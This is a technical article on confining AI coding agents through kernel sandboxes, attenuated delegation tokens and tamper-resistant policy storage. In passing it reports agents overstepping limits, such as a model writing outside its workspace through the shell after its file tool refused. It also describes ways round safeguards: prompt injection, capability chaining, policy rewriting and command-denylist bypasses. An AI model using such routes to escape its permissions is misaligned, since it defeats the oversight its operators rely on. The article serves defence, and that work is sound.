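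### Why the restriction holds, and when it doesn't

The kernel records each restriction in its own memory, which ordinary processes cannot write to, and offers no system call that restores a permission. Even an attacker who completely controls the process therefore cannot regain the permissions it gave up.

Every route to a file also goes through the kernel. In tests by Li and colleagues, a model whose file tool refused to write outside the workspace completed the write through the shell. With a Landlock ruleset on the agent's processes, the kernel would have applied the same check to both attempts. Landlock should also have prevented another problem they found, where a process could read secrets from another process's environment. A sandboxed process may inspect another only if the other is at least as restricted, and Linux applies that rule to reading its environment too.

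By Anderson's criteria, the kernel does well on tamper resistance and on always being invoked, but badly on being small enough to verify. The guarantee assumes that the kernel has no relevant bugs, and some have been found. On March 4, 2026, OpenBSD released a security fix for pledge, which had been too lax about certain system files it lets programs open. The same day it patched unveil, which could misbehave where one disk's folders are attached inside another's. Landlock has had a similar flaw, now fixed, that let a process widen its access by renaming or linking files in unusual folder arrangements.

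Sometimes a loophole is a deliberate exception. The OpenBSD 7.9 release notes (2026) describe a lock that freezes the configuration of a network-monitoring descriptor. Processes with administrator rights could still change the configuration after locking it. The developers removed this exemption after finding no software that relied on it.

Filtering system calls leaves fewer parts of the kernel open to attack, but *AI Code Sandboxes* points out that it doesn't make the remaining parts any less buggy. Formal proof might eventually reduce those bugs. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) uses AI agents to verify xv6, a small teaching kernel. Even in xv6, opening a file is complicated to specify, because the kernel looks up the path one folder at a time while other processes may be changing those folders. Linux is far larger, so for now anyone relying on these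 mechanisms has to install kernel updates promptly.

The guarantee also assumes that no program with more privileges will act on the restricted program's behalf. Security researchers call such a program a confused deputy. Set-user-ID programs are the classic case, and no_new_privs deals with them. Background services are harder to deal with because many accept requests from other programs on the same machine. A service that installs software, for example, will install it for any program allowed to request it. Under pledge, a process with the promise that permits local connections can contact such a service at any path, even if the process may not read or write files. Landlock gained rules for these connections only in later versions.

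An operator can also set up a helper on purpose, such as a seccomp supervisor, which can handle system calls for a restricted process and give it new open files. "For good" therefore means that the process can't regain a permission by itself. Someone outside can still grant it one. An operator would want this, as long as the supervisor doesn't take instructions from the agent.

The harness is the deputy to watch most closely in an agent. It usually needs network access to reach a model on the provider's servers, so it can't give up the network as a test run can. If the harness fetches web pages or edits files itself, restricting the commands it starts doesn't restrict those tools. Codex's sandbox had this limitation when Bolin described it, because it covered only Codex's own shell tool.

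### Do programs use these calls?

Even a sound mechanism is of little use if it is awkward. *A Measurement Study on the Adoption of Pledges and Unveils* (Ruohonen, Sierszecki and Tiwari, 2026) counted uses of the two calls across 19 releases of OpenBSD. Adoption grew at a roughly constant rate, and developers had converted many programs before the calls appeared in an official release. Many of the converted programs were in the main folders of user commands and administrative tools. The most common promise was for basic input and output, and programs most often unveiled paths for reading, though together they used nearly all the promises.

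The number of calls had little to do with a program's size. This is mildly encouraging because it suggests that larger programs don't need proportionally more restrictions, although counting calls doesn't measure the work of deciding where to put them. Ruohonen and colleagues conclude that restricting programs this way is less troublesome than researchers have often claimed. The study measured adoption but didn't measure how many attacks the restrictions have stopped.

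In *Sandboxing Adoption in Open Source Ecosystems*, Alhindi and Hallett (2024) examined all the packages of four open-source operating systems and found that fewer than 1% directly used seccomp, Landlock, Capsicum, pledge or unveil, though many more used them indirectly. This is compatible with the OpenBSD result, because OpenBSD's developers maintain the kernel and the basic programs together and can change both, while most packages come from people who write for many systems at once.

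An agent installs packages of the second kind, so a harness can't count on them to restrict themselves. On Linux, the harness can impose the limits from outside, so developers only have to add them to a few harnesses instead of thousands of packages.

### What the kernel can't see

All of these calls control what a process does on one machine. An email account or a hosted database is on another machine, and the local kernel handles only encrypted traffic to it. In that traffic, reading a message looks much the same as deleting the whole mailbox. The kernel can block all access to the mail server, but it can't let the agent read mail while forbidding it to send any.

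The kernel also can't allow downloads from the package registry while blocking uploads over the same connection. It can hide the file that contains the publishing credential, but any further limit has to come from the registry, through a download-only credential, or from a program between the agent and the registry that inspects and filters requests. For an agent that mostly works with online accounts, kernel restrictions protect the computer it runs on but do little to protect the accounts.

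Landlock also limits a process to 16 stacked rulesets, which a long-lived agent could use up. Trying to add a seventeenth returns an error. An agent that tightened its own permissions at the start of every task would get this error on its seventeenth task, or sooner if the software that started it had already added some rulesets. If the harness ignored the error, the task would run under the older and possibly broader rules.

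Most agents of this kind would get stuck well before that. If the first task limits the process to one project's folder and the second task concerns another project, the process can use neither folder once the second ruleset is added, because both rulesets must allow access. An agent could reach the sixteenth layer only if each task needed no access beyond what the previous task was allowed. Salaün advises building the rules once in a thread's lifetime.

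A harness can follow that advice by starting a fresh process for each task. The 16 layers then limit how deeply restricted processes can be nested, not how many tasks the agent can do. Sixteen levels should be plenty for an agent with subagents. But the parent process has to keep every permission that a future task might need. Each restriction also ends with its process. When the user resumes the session the next morning, it runs in a new process, and the kernel has no record that the old one gave anything up.

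## How can an agent pass on a permission without enlarging it?

A kernel restriction works on one machine and passes only to child processes there. If an agent hands work to a subagent on another computer, or uses an online account, the permission has to be sent as data, usually as a token. A token is a string of characters that a program presents to a server to show that it may do something. The recipient should get no more permission than the sender had, and the server should be able to confirm this even if it has no record of the recipient.

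### Lists, capabilities and the confused deputy

Most systems use access-control lists, which name the users who may use each resource. When a program requests a file by name, the system checks that file's list for the program's user. With a capability, the program instead holds the reference that gives it access, such as a file descriptor with restricted rights in FreeBSD's Capsicum.

Access-control lists and capabilities can hold exactly the same information. In a table with a row for each user, a column for each resource, and the permitted actions in each cell, access-control lists store the permissions by column and capabilities store them by row. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) argues that people were wrong to conclude from this that the choice doesn't matter. The two approaches differ in how a program picks out the permission it is using and in how permissions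 pass between programs, and the table shows neither because it only records who may do what at one moment.

The standard example comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988). A compiler on a commercial time-sharing system had permission to write to a system folder because it kept usage statistics there. The same folder held the billing file. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the system allowed the write and the billing records were destroyed.

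Every permission check was correct, but the compiler had permissions from two sources, its own job and the user's request, and a file name doesn't show which one applies. In a capability system, the user would have had to give the compiler a writable reference to the output file. The user had none for the billing file, so the request would have failed. The compiler could still have used its own reference to update the statistics.

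An agent is easier to confuse than a compiler because the names it acts on can come from anyone whose text it reads. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026), a proposed token standard, lists the invoking user, injected instructions, tool output and the model's own errors as possible sources. If an agent follows release notes that recommend a replacement package, it acts on a name supplied by a stranger, using the permission granted by the developer's credentials.

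A harness could give the upgrading agent a reference that only downloads from the registry, instead of a general web tool and the developer's password. The release notes might still influence which package the agent downloads, but the agent couldn't use that reference to publish one. Niyikiza acknowledges that text can still steer an agent anywhere within its token's scope.

Unlike a file descriptor, a token is text that a language model could copy into a report or a web request. It is safer for the harness to keep the tokens and let the model refer to them by label.

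### Can anyone predict whether a permission will leak?

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman studied this question in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), using the same table of users, resources and rights. Their model has a set of commands that each test whether certain rights are present, and then add or delete rights, or create or destroy a row or column. For example, one command might let the owner of a file give another user the right to read it. They asked whether some sequence of commands, starting from a particular table, could ever put a given right into a cell that lacked it.

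They proved that no algorithm can answer this for every set of commands. The proof builds a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, inside the table. Each square of the machine's tape becomes a user, and the rights in that user's own cell record the symbol on the square. The commands reproduce the machine's moves and create a new user whenever the tape has to grow. One command adds the right in question only if the machine halts. An algorithm that could always predict leaks could also tell whether any program halts, which Turing had proved impossible.

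The result covers all conceivable rules, so it doesn't prevent anyone from analysing a particular system. An algorithm can answer the question if each command makes only one change, or if nobody can create new users or resources, although it may take impractically long. But agents create subagents all the time, and their operators can write elaborate rules about who may approve what. No tool can check every such scheme, so a designer does better to choose rules simple enough that the answer is obvious.

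### A rule that keeps permissions from growing

The usual choice is attenuation, which means that anyone who passes on a permission passes on the same permission or a narrower one. If *R₀* is the set of actions that the first grant allows, and *Rₙ* is what the recipient holds after *n* handovers, the rule is:

*Rₙ₊₁ ⊆ Rₙ*

It follows by induction that *Rₙ ⊆ R₀* for every *n*, so an action that the first grant left out can't appear later, however long the chain grows. With no handovers, the claim is just *R₀ ⊆ R₀*. If it holds after *n* handovers, it also holds after the next one, because the next recipient's set lies inside *Rₙ*, which lies inside *R₀*.

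When an agent delegates to several subagents, each is still at the end of a chain from the first grant, so their combined permissions lie inside *R₀* no matter how many subagents there are. Similarly, if no recipient's permission may expire later than the sender's, none can outlast the first grant.

A parent that passes on all its permissions still satisfies the rule, because every set is a subset of itself. The three coding agents that Li, Huang and colleagues tested therefore followed it, even though their subagents had all of the parent's write access outside the workspace.

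A more serious gap is that subagents can combine their permissions. Suppose the upgrading agent is allowed to read a file of secrets and fetch web pages. It starts one subagent that can read the secrets but has no network access, and another that can reach the network but can't open the file. Neither can leak a secret alone. But the first subagent reports to the parent, which might copy part of the report into its instructions for the second, and the second can send it anywhere. The subagents could also pass secrets through a file in the working copy.

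The proof still holds here, since both subagents' permissions lie inside the parent's. But it limits only single actions, and the leak is a sequence of actions that are each permitted. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) calls this capability chaining and gives the example of a tool that reads files and a tool that sends email.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* and *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) both propose stopping a session that has read a secret from publishing anything externally. With several agents, a record of past access has to follow the information through reports, shared files and stored notes, and any agent that might have seen the secret has to lose its network access. That could halt a package upgrade. It is often simpler to keep the secret away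 from all the agents and have the harness add it to the requests that need it.

The proof also assumes a single first grant. An agent that works for two people may hold a grant from each, and together the grants allow more than either person could alone. The agent has to choose the right grant for each request, as Hardy's compiler had to. Niyikiza's draft reduces this danger by putting a fingerprint of the parent token into each derived token, so nobody can pass off a token from one task as part of another.

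The rule also doesn't preserve the purpose of a task. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, warn that small misunderstandings can spread down a long chain of agents, because each agent carries out any request that doesn't clearly break a rule. The last agent may have very few permissions and still use them for something nobody wanted.

### Macaroons

In *Macaroons*, Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014) describe an efficient way to enforce attenuation. A macaroon resembles a cookie, the token that a website stores in a browser to recognise a logged-in user. Birgisson and colleagues point out in their slides that cookies are easy to steal and carry broad authority. Macaroons are also bearer tokens, which anyone who has them can use, but a holder can add restrictions to a macaroon before passing it on (Hacking Distributed, 2014).

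The method relies on HMAC, a function that takes a secret key and a message and produces a short tag. Only someone with the key can feasibly compute the right tag for a new message, and nobody can feasibly recover the key from a tag.

The server keeps a secret key *k*. It issues a macaroon with an identifier *id* and the tag

*t₀ = HMAC(k, id)*

To add a condition *c₁*, which Birgisson and colleagues call a caveat, the holder uses the old tag as the key for a new one:

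*t₁ = HMAC(t₀, c₁)*

Each further condition works the same way, with *tᵢ = HMAC(tᵢ₋₁, cᵢ)*. The recipient gets the identifier, the list of conditions and the latest tag, but none of the earlier tags.

When someone presents the macaroon, the server recomputes the series of tags from *k* and compares the last one with the tag it received. It then checks that the request meets every condition. If *A* is the set of requests the original macaroon allowed and *Cᵢ* is the set of requests that meet condition *cᵢ*, the holder can make only the requests in *A ∩ C₁ ∩ … ∩ Cₙ*. Landlock's stacked rulesets combine the same way.

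A holder can add a condition using only the latest tag. Removing the last condition would require the previous tag, which was the HMAC key used to produce the latest one and can't be recovered from it. Changing a condition in the middle also fails, because it would alter every later tag.

Suppose the package registry issues macaroons, and the developer has one that allows both downloads and publication. Three conditions would narrow it for the upgrade:

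| Step | Who adds the condition | Condition | New tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The developer, before starting the agent | *c₁*: downloads only | *t₁ = HMAC(t₀, c₁)* |
| 2 | The harness, before starting a subagent | *c₂*: only the three packages due for an upgrade | *t₂ = HMAC(t₁, c₂)* |
| 3 | The subagent's harness, before running a download script | *c₃*: valid for the next ten minutes | *t₃ = HMAC(t₂, c₃)* |

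The script receives *id*, *c₁*, *c₂*, *c₃* and *t₃*, and nobody has to contact the registry until the script downloads something. To publish a package, the script would have to remove *c₁*, which would require *t₀*. Unlike the kernel, the registry can separate downloads from uploads, if it supports macaroons and understands the conditions. It also has to refuse any macaroon with a condition it doesn't recognise, since ignoring the condition would remove an intended limit.

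### The wider token still works

Adding a condition creates a narrower token without cancelling the old one. After step 2, the harness still has the macaroon with tag *t₁* and can use it to download any package in the registry. That token remains valid until it expires or the registry stops accepting it.

A holder that narrows its macaroon can keep a copy of the original, so the narrowing limits only the people and programs that receive the new macaroon. To limit itself, the holder has to discard the original, and nobody else can verify that it kept no copy. A kernel restriction such as a Landlock ruleset, by contrast, limits the process that applies it, and that process cannot undo it.

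With coding agents, one process can often read secrets from another's environment, as in the tests by Li, Huang and colleagues. If the harness stores the wider macaroon in its environment, a subagent given a narrower one may be able to read the original. The harness should pass on only the narrow macaroon and keep the wide one under another user account or on another machine.

### Signed chains

Macaroons have another limitation that matters when several organisations are involved. A server needs the secret key to check a macaroon, and anyone with that key can also create new ones. *Agent Delegation Chain* (Asor, 2026) gives this as a reason to look for an alternative. A company may be willing to share the key among its own servers but is unlikely to give it to a supplier.

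OAuth, the standard that lets an app use someone's online account without the password, has a procedure for exchanging a token for a narrower one. The procedure requires a call to the authorization server, which issues tokens, at every handover. Tallam adds that OAuth doesn't enforce narrowing along the chain, so a program may receive a token that allows more than an intermediary's token did.

Several drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, therefore use public-key signatures. Only the holder of a private key can produce a signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. In Niyikiza's draft, an issuer signs a first token that lists the tools an agent may use, the arguments it may give them, and the agent's public key. The agent can then sign a narrower token for a subagent, containing the subagent's public key. A server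 can check the whole chain using only the issuer's public key, without contacting the issuer.

In Niyikiza's scheme, the server tests the request against the last token alone, so it must also correctly verify that each token is no broader than the one before. With macaroons, it only had to test every condition against the request. If the first token allows downloads of any package, the next may list three packages, and the one after that may name one of the three. A token that allows every package except one could not follow the list of three, because it would allow packages not on the list.

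If permissions could be arbitrary programs, no algorithm could always decide whether one permits only what another permits. The draft therefore uses only simple constraints, such as exact values, ranges and lists. It sets a fixed rule for each pair of constraints it allows, and servers must reject all other pairs. Some useful policies can't be expressed with these constraints, but that seems a reasonable trade-off for a check that always gives an answer.

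On the OAuth mailing list, Neil Madden pointed out that adding a condition to a macaroon removes the previous tag, whereas a signed chain includes all the parent tokens. A subagent given a signed chain therefore receives a copy of every wider token above its own. Niki Aimable Niyikiza (2026) replied that parent tokens stay valid on purpose, because an agent may start several subagents and continue working itself. To use a token, an agent must also sign the request with the private key tied to that token, so a subagent can't use its copy of the parent's token without the parent's key.

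This works only if agents keep their keys secret from one another. Niyikiza replies that the protocol assumes this and leaves key storage to whoever deploys it. Coding agents often run a parent and subagent under one user account, where both might be able to read the same key file. The subagent could then use the parent's token as its own, so narrowing the subagent's permission would not restrict it.

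Niyikiza's company, Tenuo, has built a reference implementation that derives tokens and verifies chains. A systematic search with up to eight constraints and eight values found no case in which a derived token exceeds its parent. This is good evidence for small cases but not a proof, and verification of the numeric and structural rules is still in progress. The draft has no formal standing at the IETF and expires on December 17, 2026, unless Niyikiza renews it.

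At least four other drafts from 2026 address the same problem:

- Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens*, add a verifiable record of each handover to ordinary OAuth tokens.
- Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization*, bind each token to a key and let its holder delegate part of it without contacting the authorization server.
- Hassan (2026), in *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents*, requires the server to check every link in the chain, not just the last.
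- Asor (2026), in *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains*, limits each handover in scope, magnitude and time.

An earlier version of Asor's draft said that it was meant to converge with Niyikiza's. The drafts largely agree that authority should only shrink when it is passed on, and they differ mainly in format. An operator who adopts one now may have to switch later.

### Deciding how much to pass on

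A token format can keep a permission from growing, but someone still has to decide how much permission a task needs. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, derive that limit from the user's request. A gateway between the agent and its tools reads the user's message and creates a short-lived certificate listing the kinds of action, the resources and the effects that the request justifies. The gateway hides tools that don't fit the certificate and checks every proposed call against it. Web pages, attachments and the agent's own earlier output can't contribute to the certificate.

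If a user asks the agent to delete record 123 because it is a duplicate, the certificate covers only that record, so a call to delete record 124 fails. A request to find duplicates, show them and delete the one the user approves would produce two certificates. The first allows only reading, and the gateway issues the second, for deletion, after the user chooses a record.

Zhu and Wang claim that the agent can't exceed the operator's standing policy, whatever the certificate contains, because each action has to pass both checks. Their claim about the user's request is weaker. Whether the agent stays within that request depends on the quality of the certificate, and a model may help write the certificate and can misread the request.

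In 306 end-to-end trials, a prototype with language models completed no unsafe actions. The gateway still accepted more authority than it should have at rates of 9% to 27%, but only in drafts that had not yet taken effect. A stricter procedure removed these drafts but made the system substantially less useful. Most of the tasks were synthetic, so the rates may not carry over to real work. Still, the results suggest that working out what a user meant is now harder than enforcing the subset rule, and that safety depends heavily on how carefully someone reviews the drafts.

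Tallam's architecture deals with longer chains, in which a person delegates to a planning agent, which delegates to another agent, and so on. It makes one decision about each action, based on the whole chain, and enforces it through existing network, identity, device and data controls. If *Kᵢ* is the set of unexpired permissions recorded at step *i*, the last agent may use only the permissions in *K₀ ∩ K₁ ∩ … ∩ Kₙ*.

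Tallam argues that this rules out the confused deputy, because a deputy can never do more than its caller. In Hardy's case it would have protected the billing file, but it would also have stopped the compiler from updating its statistics, since the user had no right to write those either. An intersection is too strict for the many services that exist to do things their callers can't do directly. It also doesn't stop injected instructions. When release notes mislead the upgrading agent, the chain still runs from the developer to the agent and doesn't include whoever wrote the notes.

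A more useful idea in Tallam's paper is to attach approvals to effects instead of tools. An operator might require approval for every email to an outsider, but an agent could still send the outsider a meeting's details through a calendar invitation. Requiring approval to send any information outside the organisation covers both, if someone has correctly labelled every tool that can send it.

Tallam implemented the code that makes decisions and simulated the agents and controls. The decision code computed the right permissions for all 5,000 randomly generated chains and rejected all 5,000 attempts to delegate a permission that the parent lacked. Intersecting sets is easy, so this mainly shows that the code has no obvious bug. The timing is more informative because it shows that speed is no reason to leave the check out. A decision took about 5 to 15 microseconds on average, which is negligible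 next to the time a model takes to respond.

### Identity and payments

A server may also need to identify the user an agent acts for. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), South and colleagues proposed adding two credentials to the existing OAuth system. One identifies the agent, and the other, a delegation token, links the agent to a particular user and states what the agent may do. The user could describe the limits in ordinary language, and software would translate them into rules that a server can enforce and an auditor can read. The paper does not test a working system. The translation would face the same difficulty as Zhu and Wang's certificates, because a valid signature would still authorise the wrong actions if the software mistranslated the user's limits.

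Payments need this kind of evidence more than most activities do, because a shop and a bank may later disagree about what the customer approved. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses signed records called mandates. When the customer is present, a cart mandate records their approval of particular items at a particular price. If the agent will buy something later on its own, the customer signs an intent mandate in advance, with conditions such as a maximum price and a deadline. A payment mandate shows the bank or card network that an agent took part.

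In shopping, attenuation means that the later purchase should fit inside the earlier mandate. Software can easily compare a price with a limit, but checking whether a pair of shoes matches the customer's description is less mechanical. The signature helps settle a dispute by showing what the customer agreed to, but the agent may already have bought the wrong shoes. The sample code Google released with the specification shows that developers can build the format, but not how often a mandate would prevent a bad purchase.

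### Do signed limits fail more safely than policies?

In *AgentKernel*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim for signatures. They propose a security layer between an agent and its models, tools and storage. They argue that ordinary policy engines "fail open", meaning that the engine grants whatever an overly permissive policy allows, and nothing else can catch the error because the policy is the final authority.

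In AgentKernel, the developer signs an outer limit for the agent, the operator grants some part of it, and the security layer can narrow it further for each situation. The agent gets only what all three allow:

*S = S_developer ∩ S_operator ∩ S_context*

When an agent starts a subagent, the layer checks that the subagent's limit fits inside the parent's before it issues any credentials.

The argument is right about mistakes made later in the chain. Suppose the developer of the upgrading agent doesn't include publication among the actions the signed limit allows, and an operator in a hurry then writes a rule that allows everything. The agent still can't publish, though it could if the operator's rule were the only authority.

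The argument doesn't help with the first limit, because someone has to write that limit too. If the developer signs a limit that covers every registry operation, the signature preserves the mistake. Zou and colleagues concede that their guarantees assume correct limits, and they leave open who should write them. The protection also depends on people making different mistakes. If three parties each independently included publication by mistake 5% of the time, all three would do so in about one in 8,000 cases. If the operator copies the developer's template, it copies any mistakes too, so the two count as only one independent check.

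Most of this protection comes from the intersection and would work without signatures. A policy engine can require every applicable policy to allow an action and refuse anything that no policy mentions. Claude Code's managed settings, which users can't override, already limit the effects of some later mistakes without requiring users to sign anything. Signatures are valuable when limits pass between organisations, or through storage that an agent can write to, because they let the recipient check who set a limit and whether anyone has changed it since.

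Zou and colleagues also say that signature verification, not policy evaluation, enforces the subset relation, but this merges two separate checks. A valid signature shows who approved a limit and that it hasn't changed. Checking that a subagent's limit fits inside its parent's requires comparing the two, and a bug in that comparison would allow a properly signed limit that is too wide. Niyikiza's draft keeps the checks separate and includes a warning that a server that skips the comparison provides no containment.

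A signature limits an agent only if the server checks it. According to GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026), a server involved in OpenAI's July 2026 incident issued new tokens without validating the signatures on existing ones. A system that relies on signatures can therefore fail open, as a policy engine can, and the failure may be harder to notice because honest users' tokens still work.

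The case for AgentKernel rests on design arguments so far. Zou and colleagues have left formal verification and a full study of its speed and security for later. They also assume that the agent can reach its models, tools and storage only through AgentKernel. A password left in the agent's environment would let it bypass AgentKernel and its signed limits.

Operators can test that the server refuses four kinds of token: one with an invalid signature, one that has expired, one with an unknown condition, and one that is correctly signed but grants more than its parent. Tests that use only valid tokens would miss the fault that GitLab describes.

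## Where should an agent's permissions be stored and checked?

An agent's permission policy and the program that checks it before each action should both be kept outside the account that the agent runs under. Otherwise the agent may be able to edit the policy to grant itself any permission, or bypass the program and act unchecked. Coding agents usually run under the developer's own account, so this separation takes deliberate effort.

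There are seven common places to keep a policy. The last column of the table assumes that the agent controls the user's account, meaning it can run any program as that user. A coding agent with an unrestricted shell can do this.

| Where the policy is | Who can change it | What breaks if the agent controls the user's account |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | Anyone whose text the agent reads can override it | Everything, since no program enforces the rule |
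| A settings file in the project | The user, anyone who contributes to the project, and often the agent | The agent can rewrite the policy |
| A file owned by another account | That account and the administrator | The file survives, but the agent can start programs that never read it |
| Managed settings | The administrator, or a server the administrator uses | Same as above |
| A read-only mount or immutable file | Whoever can remount the folder or clear the flag | Same as above |
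| A separate policy service | The people who run the service | The policy survives, but the agent can skip the service for anything it has a credential for |
| The remote service itself | Whoever administers the account there | Limits on one credential survive, but the agent can use any stronger credential it finds |

The harness that reads the managed settings runs as the user, so an agent with an unrestricted shell can bypass the permission check without changing the settings file. Protecting the file therefore works only when something also confines the agent's processes, such as the kernel restrictions described earlier.

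On Unix-like systems, the right to delete or replace a file depends on the folder it is in, not the file itself. A developer can therefore replace a policy file that belongs to the administrator if it is in the developer's working copy, so the administrator has to own the folder too.

A policy service avoids both problems by keeping the rules and the decision away from the agent. Sharma and Grossman (2026), in *AC4A*, describe a framework that intercepts an agent's calls to online services and its actions on web pages. Users grant permissions through a dashboard, and the agent can't change them unless a user allows it. For each kind of action, the framework takes the resources *N* that the call needs and subtracts the granted sets *H₁* to *Hₖ* one at a time. It allows the call only if nothing is left:

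*N \ (H₁ ∪ H₂ ∪ … ∪ Hₖ) = ∅*

Two grants, one for each half of March, would together let an agent read the whole month's calendar. Each application supplies its own subtraction function, so a mistake in the calendar's function could let the agent read events that the grants don't cover.

*aiAuthZ* (2026) goes further by moving the permission decision to a different machine and tying each decision to the user who sent the message. The link to the user should help most when several people instruct one agent, because the agent's identity doesn't show who asked for what.

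A policy service still controls only the requests that pass through it. If the developer's publishing credential is in their home folder, the upgrading agent could use it and bypass the service. It is better for the service to hold the credential and add it to approved requests. Limits on an online account are strongest when set on the account itself, because the registry can then refuse uploads from a download-only credential whatever happens on the developer's machine.

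### Rules that a file's owner can't lift

On most systems, the owner of a file decides who may use it. An agent running as the developer counts as the owner, so it can remove any protection the developer has put on their files. Under mandatory access control, an administrator also writes rules for the whole machine, which the kernel enforces regardless of the owner's choices. In SELinux, a Linux implementation, every process and file carries a label, and the rules use these labels to determine what a process may do to a file or another process.

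An administrator could label the harness and everything it starts as "agent", and forbid "agent" processes from writing to files labelled "policy". The developer and the agent would still share an account, but only the developer could edit the policy. However, somebody would have to write rules for every program the agent may need. Linux distributions that ship with SELinux often leave a logged-in user's own programs unconfined because such rules are hard to get right.

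The best-known mandatory rules come from military security. The Bell–LaPadula model gives each file a level and each person or program a clearance. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, applied it to an agent that could read files and send email:

- The agent may read a file only if *clearance(agent) ≥ level(file)*.
- The agent may email someone only if *clearance(recipient) ≥ clearance(agent)*.

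The email rule blocks even harmless messages to people with a lower clearance, but it removes the need to inspect messages for secrets. In the test, a document contained instructions to send top-secret merger plans to an outsider. An agent with only a warning in its prompt sent them in all five trials. With the rules in place, the agent never sent them, and it still completed a harmless summary every time.

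A simpler measure is to store the agent's permission policy in an immutable file. On FreeBSD, an administrator can set a flag on a file that stops everyone from changing, renaming or deleting it. An attacker with administrator rights could clear the flag, so the BSD systems also have a kernel setting called securelevel. At level 1 or above, nobody can clear such flags, and on FreeBSD nobody can lower the level while the machine is running. Changing the policy then requires a restart, normally by someone at the console.

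The immutable flag has to cover the startup scripts as well as the policy file. These scripts run before the securelevel is raised, so an attacker who can edit one can change the policy at the next restart. The folders above the policy file need protection too. This setup suits a server whose policy changes twice a year much better than a laptop whose owner adds a rule every week. Linux has an immutable flag but no securelevel, so a program with full administrator rights can normally clear the flag.

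For an agent in a container, a read-only mount probably gives the most protection for the effort. The agent can read the policy folder but can't write to it, and an ordinary process in the container lacks the privileges to change the mount. The administrator can still edit the policy file from outside the container.

### An old policy with a valid signature

Signing a policy stops the agent from editing it but doesn't prevent a rollback, in which someone replaces the current policy with an older one. Suppose the operator's policy in March let the upgrading agent publish packages, and a new policy in June removed that permission. Both files have valid signatures, so if someone replaces the June file with the March file, the signature check passes and the agent can publish again.

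A version counter prevents an old signed policy from replacing a newer one. The operator includes a number *v* in the signed text of each policy, and the checking program stores the highest number *m* it has accepted. It accepts a policy only if the signature is valid and *v ≥ m*, and then sets *m* to *v*. If the March policy is version 7 and the June policy is version 8, the program rejects version 7 once it has accepted version 8. An operator who wants the March rules back signs them again as version 9.

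The counter needs as much protection as the policy. If *m* is in a file the agent can write to, the agent can reset it, and restoring the whole disk from a backup resets it by accident. Some security chips have a counter that can only go up, which solves both problems. A policy service can also keep the counter on its own machine.

A counter doesn't protect against a new policy that never arrives. If someone blocks the June download, the program keeps running on version 7, with no sign that anything is wrong. An expiry date in each policy limits how long this can last, provided the checking program has a reliable clock. Li and colleagues found in tests that agents accept a false time from a tool. They recommend that the harness supply the time and evaluate such conditions outside the model.

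### How Claude Code stores and orders its rules

Claude Code combines several of these places. A team can keep shared permission rules in the project's repository, each developer can add more, and an organisation can set managed rules that take precedence over both. According to Anthropic's documentation, if the user approves a shell command and chooses not to be asked again, Claude Code saves a rule in a settings file at the root of the repository, and the rule applies to every later session there. Approval to edit files lasts only until the session ends.

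Long-lived approvals are therefore stored in the project folder, where the agent works. Claude Code treats its own settings folder as a protected path, but bypass mode skips even the prompts for writes to protected paths. Anthropic recommends that mode only for containers and virtual machines. Any settings file can disable bypass mode, but doing so is most useful in managed settings, where nobody can override it.

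A project folder can also be malicious from the start, because other people write its files. Rashidi describes two flaws in Claude Code, both since fixed, that took effect before the user had said whether to trust a newly opened project. One could run the project's code, and the other could leak data, including the user's Anthropic API keys.

When several rules match a call, Claude Code checks deny rules first, then rules that require a prompt, then allow rules, and the first match decides. A more specific rule gets no priority. If a deny rule blocks every command for a cloud service, an allow rule for one harmless command has no effect. Let *Aᵢ* be the calls that settings file *i* allows and *Dᵢ* the calls it denies. Leaving prompts aside, the calls that run automatically because of these rules are:

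*(A₁ ∪ … ∪ Aₙ) \ (D₁ ∪ … ∪ Dₙ)*

A deny rule in the managed settings therefore still applies whatever a project adds. But any file can add an allow rule for a call that no file denies. An organisation that wants to limit what an agent can do has to write deny rules for everything outside the limit, or stop other files from adding allow rules.

The precedence of deny rules is sound, but writing enough of them for shell commands is nearly impossible, because a rule about a command's text can't cover every way to get the same effect. Rashidi reports on ShellSieve, a system that used a language model to look for ways around 1,709 lists of forbidden commands published on GitHub and tested those bypasses in a sandbox. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were fragile, depending on the kind of bypass. Denying a whole tool is more reliable, because Claude Code then removes the tool so that the model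 can't see or call it.

An operator can also have Claude Code run a hook on each call, which allows more careful checks than text patterns do. But the hook adds little protection if its code is in a folder the agent can edit.

### Grading the defences

Here are the full grades that Li and colleagues gave by Anderson's criteria. The first four defences work through the model itself, and the other seven are outside it:

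| Defence | Resists bypass | Resists tampering | Verifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the system prompt | No | No | No |
| Marking untrusted text in the prompt | No | No | No |
| Training the model to rank instructions | Partly | No | No |
| Training the model to separate instructions from data | Partly | No | No |
| Hooks on tool calls | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Tracking information flow, or isolating untrusted text in a second model | Yes | Yes | Partly |
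| Limiting which tools the agent may call | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Proactive monitoring | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| A language for runtime constraints | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Formal policy enforcement | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A sandbox around the agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |

These grades are generous to the external defences in two ways. "Verifiable" means that someone can check the policy in advance, whereas Anderson wanted the mechanism to be small enough to test completely. A sandbox that relies on the Linux kernel meets the first standard but clearly not the second. The grades for tampering also assume that each defence is stored where the agent can't change it. A hook whose settings the agent can rewrite, as all three tested agents could in bypass mode, wouldn't deserve its "yes".

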